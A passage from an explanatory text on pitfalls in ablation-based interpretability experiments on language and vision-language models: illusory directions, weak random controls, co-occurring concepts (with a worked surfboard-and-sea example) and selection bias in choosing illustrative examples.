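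Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models, both in completing sentences with the right name and in recalling facts. They also connected the mechanism to weight editing, which offers one explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues observed.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this argument. They show that explanations most people would find reasonable can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They also attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic of the example still holds, but the dispute makes it uncertain how often such failures occur. The risk is probably greatest when an optimiser searches for the direction that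 changes the caption most, because it could select an inactive pathway with a strong effect.

### Parts that matter for everything

Even when an ablated part is necessary for the concept under study, many other things may depend on it too. Li and Subramani tested this by finding a set of components for each language task, then measuring how ablating each set affected all the tasks. For most tasks, ablating the task's own set hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But it hurt hardly more than ablating the other tasks' sets, with an average difference in accuracy loss of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the components.

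Ablating random parts is too weak a control for a claim about a particular concept. The sets Li and Subramani found consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which would beat a random control on almost any task. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. A stricter control is to ablate parts selected in the same way for an unrelated concept.

*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses this design, masking the heads selected for one function while testing another. It also reports that masking more than 25% of heads at random sharply reduces performance. Ablations that large may cause enough general damage to hide any difference between the target group and the control.

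In Lietzow and colleagues' colour experiment, ablating the selected heads had a specific effect. It changed 68% to 96% of the answers, depending on the model, when the question was about a strawberry's usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% when the question was about the colour in the picture. The models could still report the pictured colour, but if the researchers had only counted lost mentions of "red", the heads might have seemed to carry colour in general.

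### Concepts that appear together

Some concepts appear together so often in training images that an experimenter may remove both without noticing. Yip found such correlations between words with dissimilar meanings in captioning experiments. The images used to find a direction can also introduce this problem.

Suppose one axis of an activation represents surfboards and another represents the sea. The sea appears in 90% of the photographs with surfboards and 10% of those without. To find a direction that represents surfboards, an experimenter subtracts the average activation for photographs without surfboards from the average for those with them, which gives $(1, 0.8)$. The table shows what happens when the experimenter projects this direction out.

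| Photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Surfboard at sea | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Surfboard on a car | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |
| Sea without a surfboard | (0, 1) | (−0.49, 0.61) |

The ablation almost eliminates both the surfboard component and the sea component on the typical surfing photograph. On the photograph of a surfboard on a car, 39% of the surfboard component remains, so the ablation's apparent success on the surfing photograph depended partly on the sea.

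An experimenter can detect this error by testing the ablation on photographs that contain only one of the two concepts. They can avoid it by choosing two groups in which the sea is equally common, so that the difference between the groups' averages is $(1, 0)$. If suitable photographs are rare, they can create a matched pair by editing the surfboard out of a picture, as long as the edit doesn't change the waves.

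Ablating a direction that correctly represents surfboards can also remove "waves" from the caption if the decoder has learned to mention the two together. Asking the model directly whether the picture shows the sea can help determine whether the ablation also removed information about the sea.

### Examples chosen because they look convincing

Researchers naturally choose captions that lose exactly one word as illustrations because they are memorable, but a search through many units will produce such captions by chance. Suppose random variation in wording removes "dog" from 10% of captions even when an ablation has no effect. If an experimenter tests 512 units that don't affect the word, using 20 photographs for each, about six will appear to remove it from at least 30% of the captions.

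Testing the same six units on new photographs reveals the mistake, because the loss should return to about 10%. The experimenter has to choose the units before looking at the new captions. For example, Li and Subramani selected components on 1,000 examples per task and measured the effect of ablating them on 200 others. Ahmad and colleagues fixed their list of directions before changing the signal, fitted a line for each direction at three signal strengths, and tested it at two more. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range of responses.

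Held-out photographs can share the bias of the original set. If they all show surfboards at sea too, an ablation that fails to separate the two concepts will pass again. New photographs also cannot correct for selective reporting. If an experimenter tests 30 features and each has a 10% chance of producing a striking caption, the chance of finding at least three is 59%. Three striking captions are therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter reports how many features they tried.
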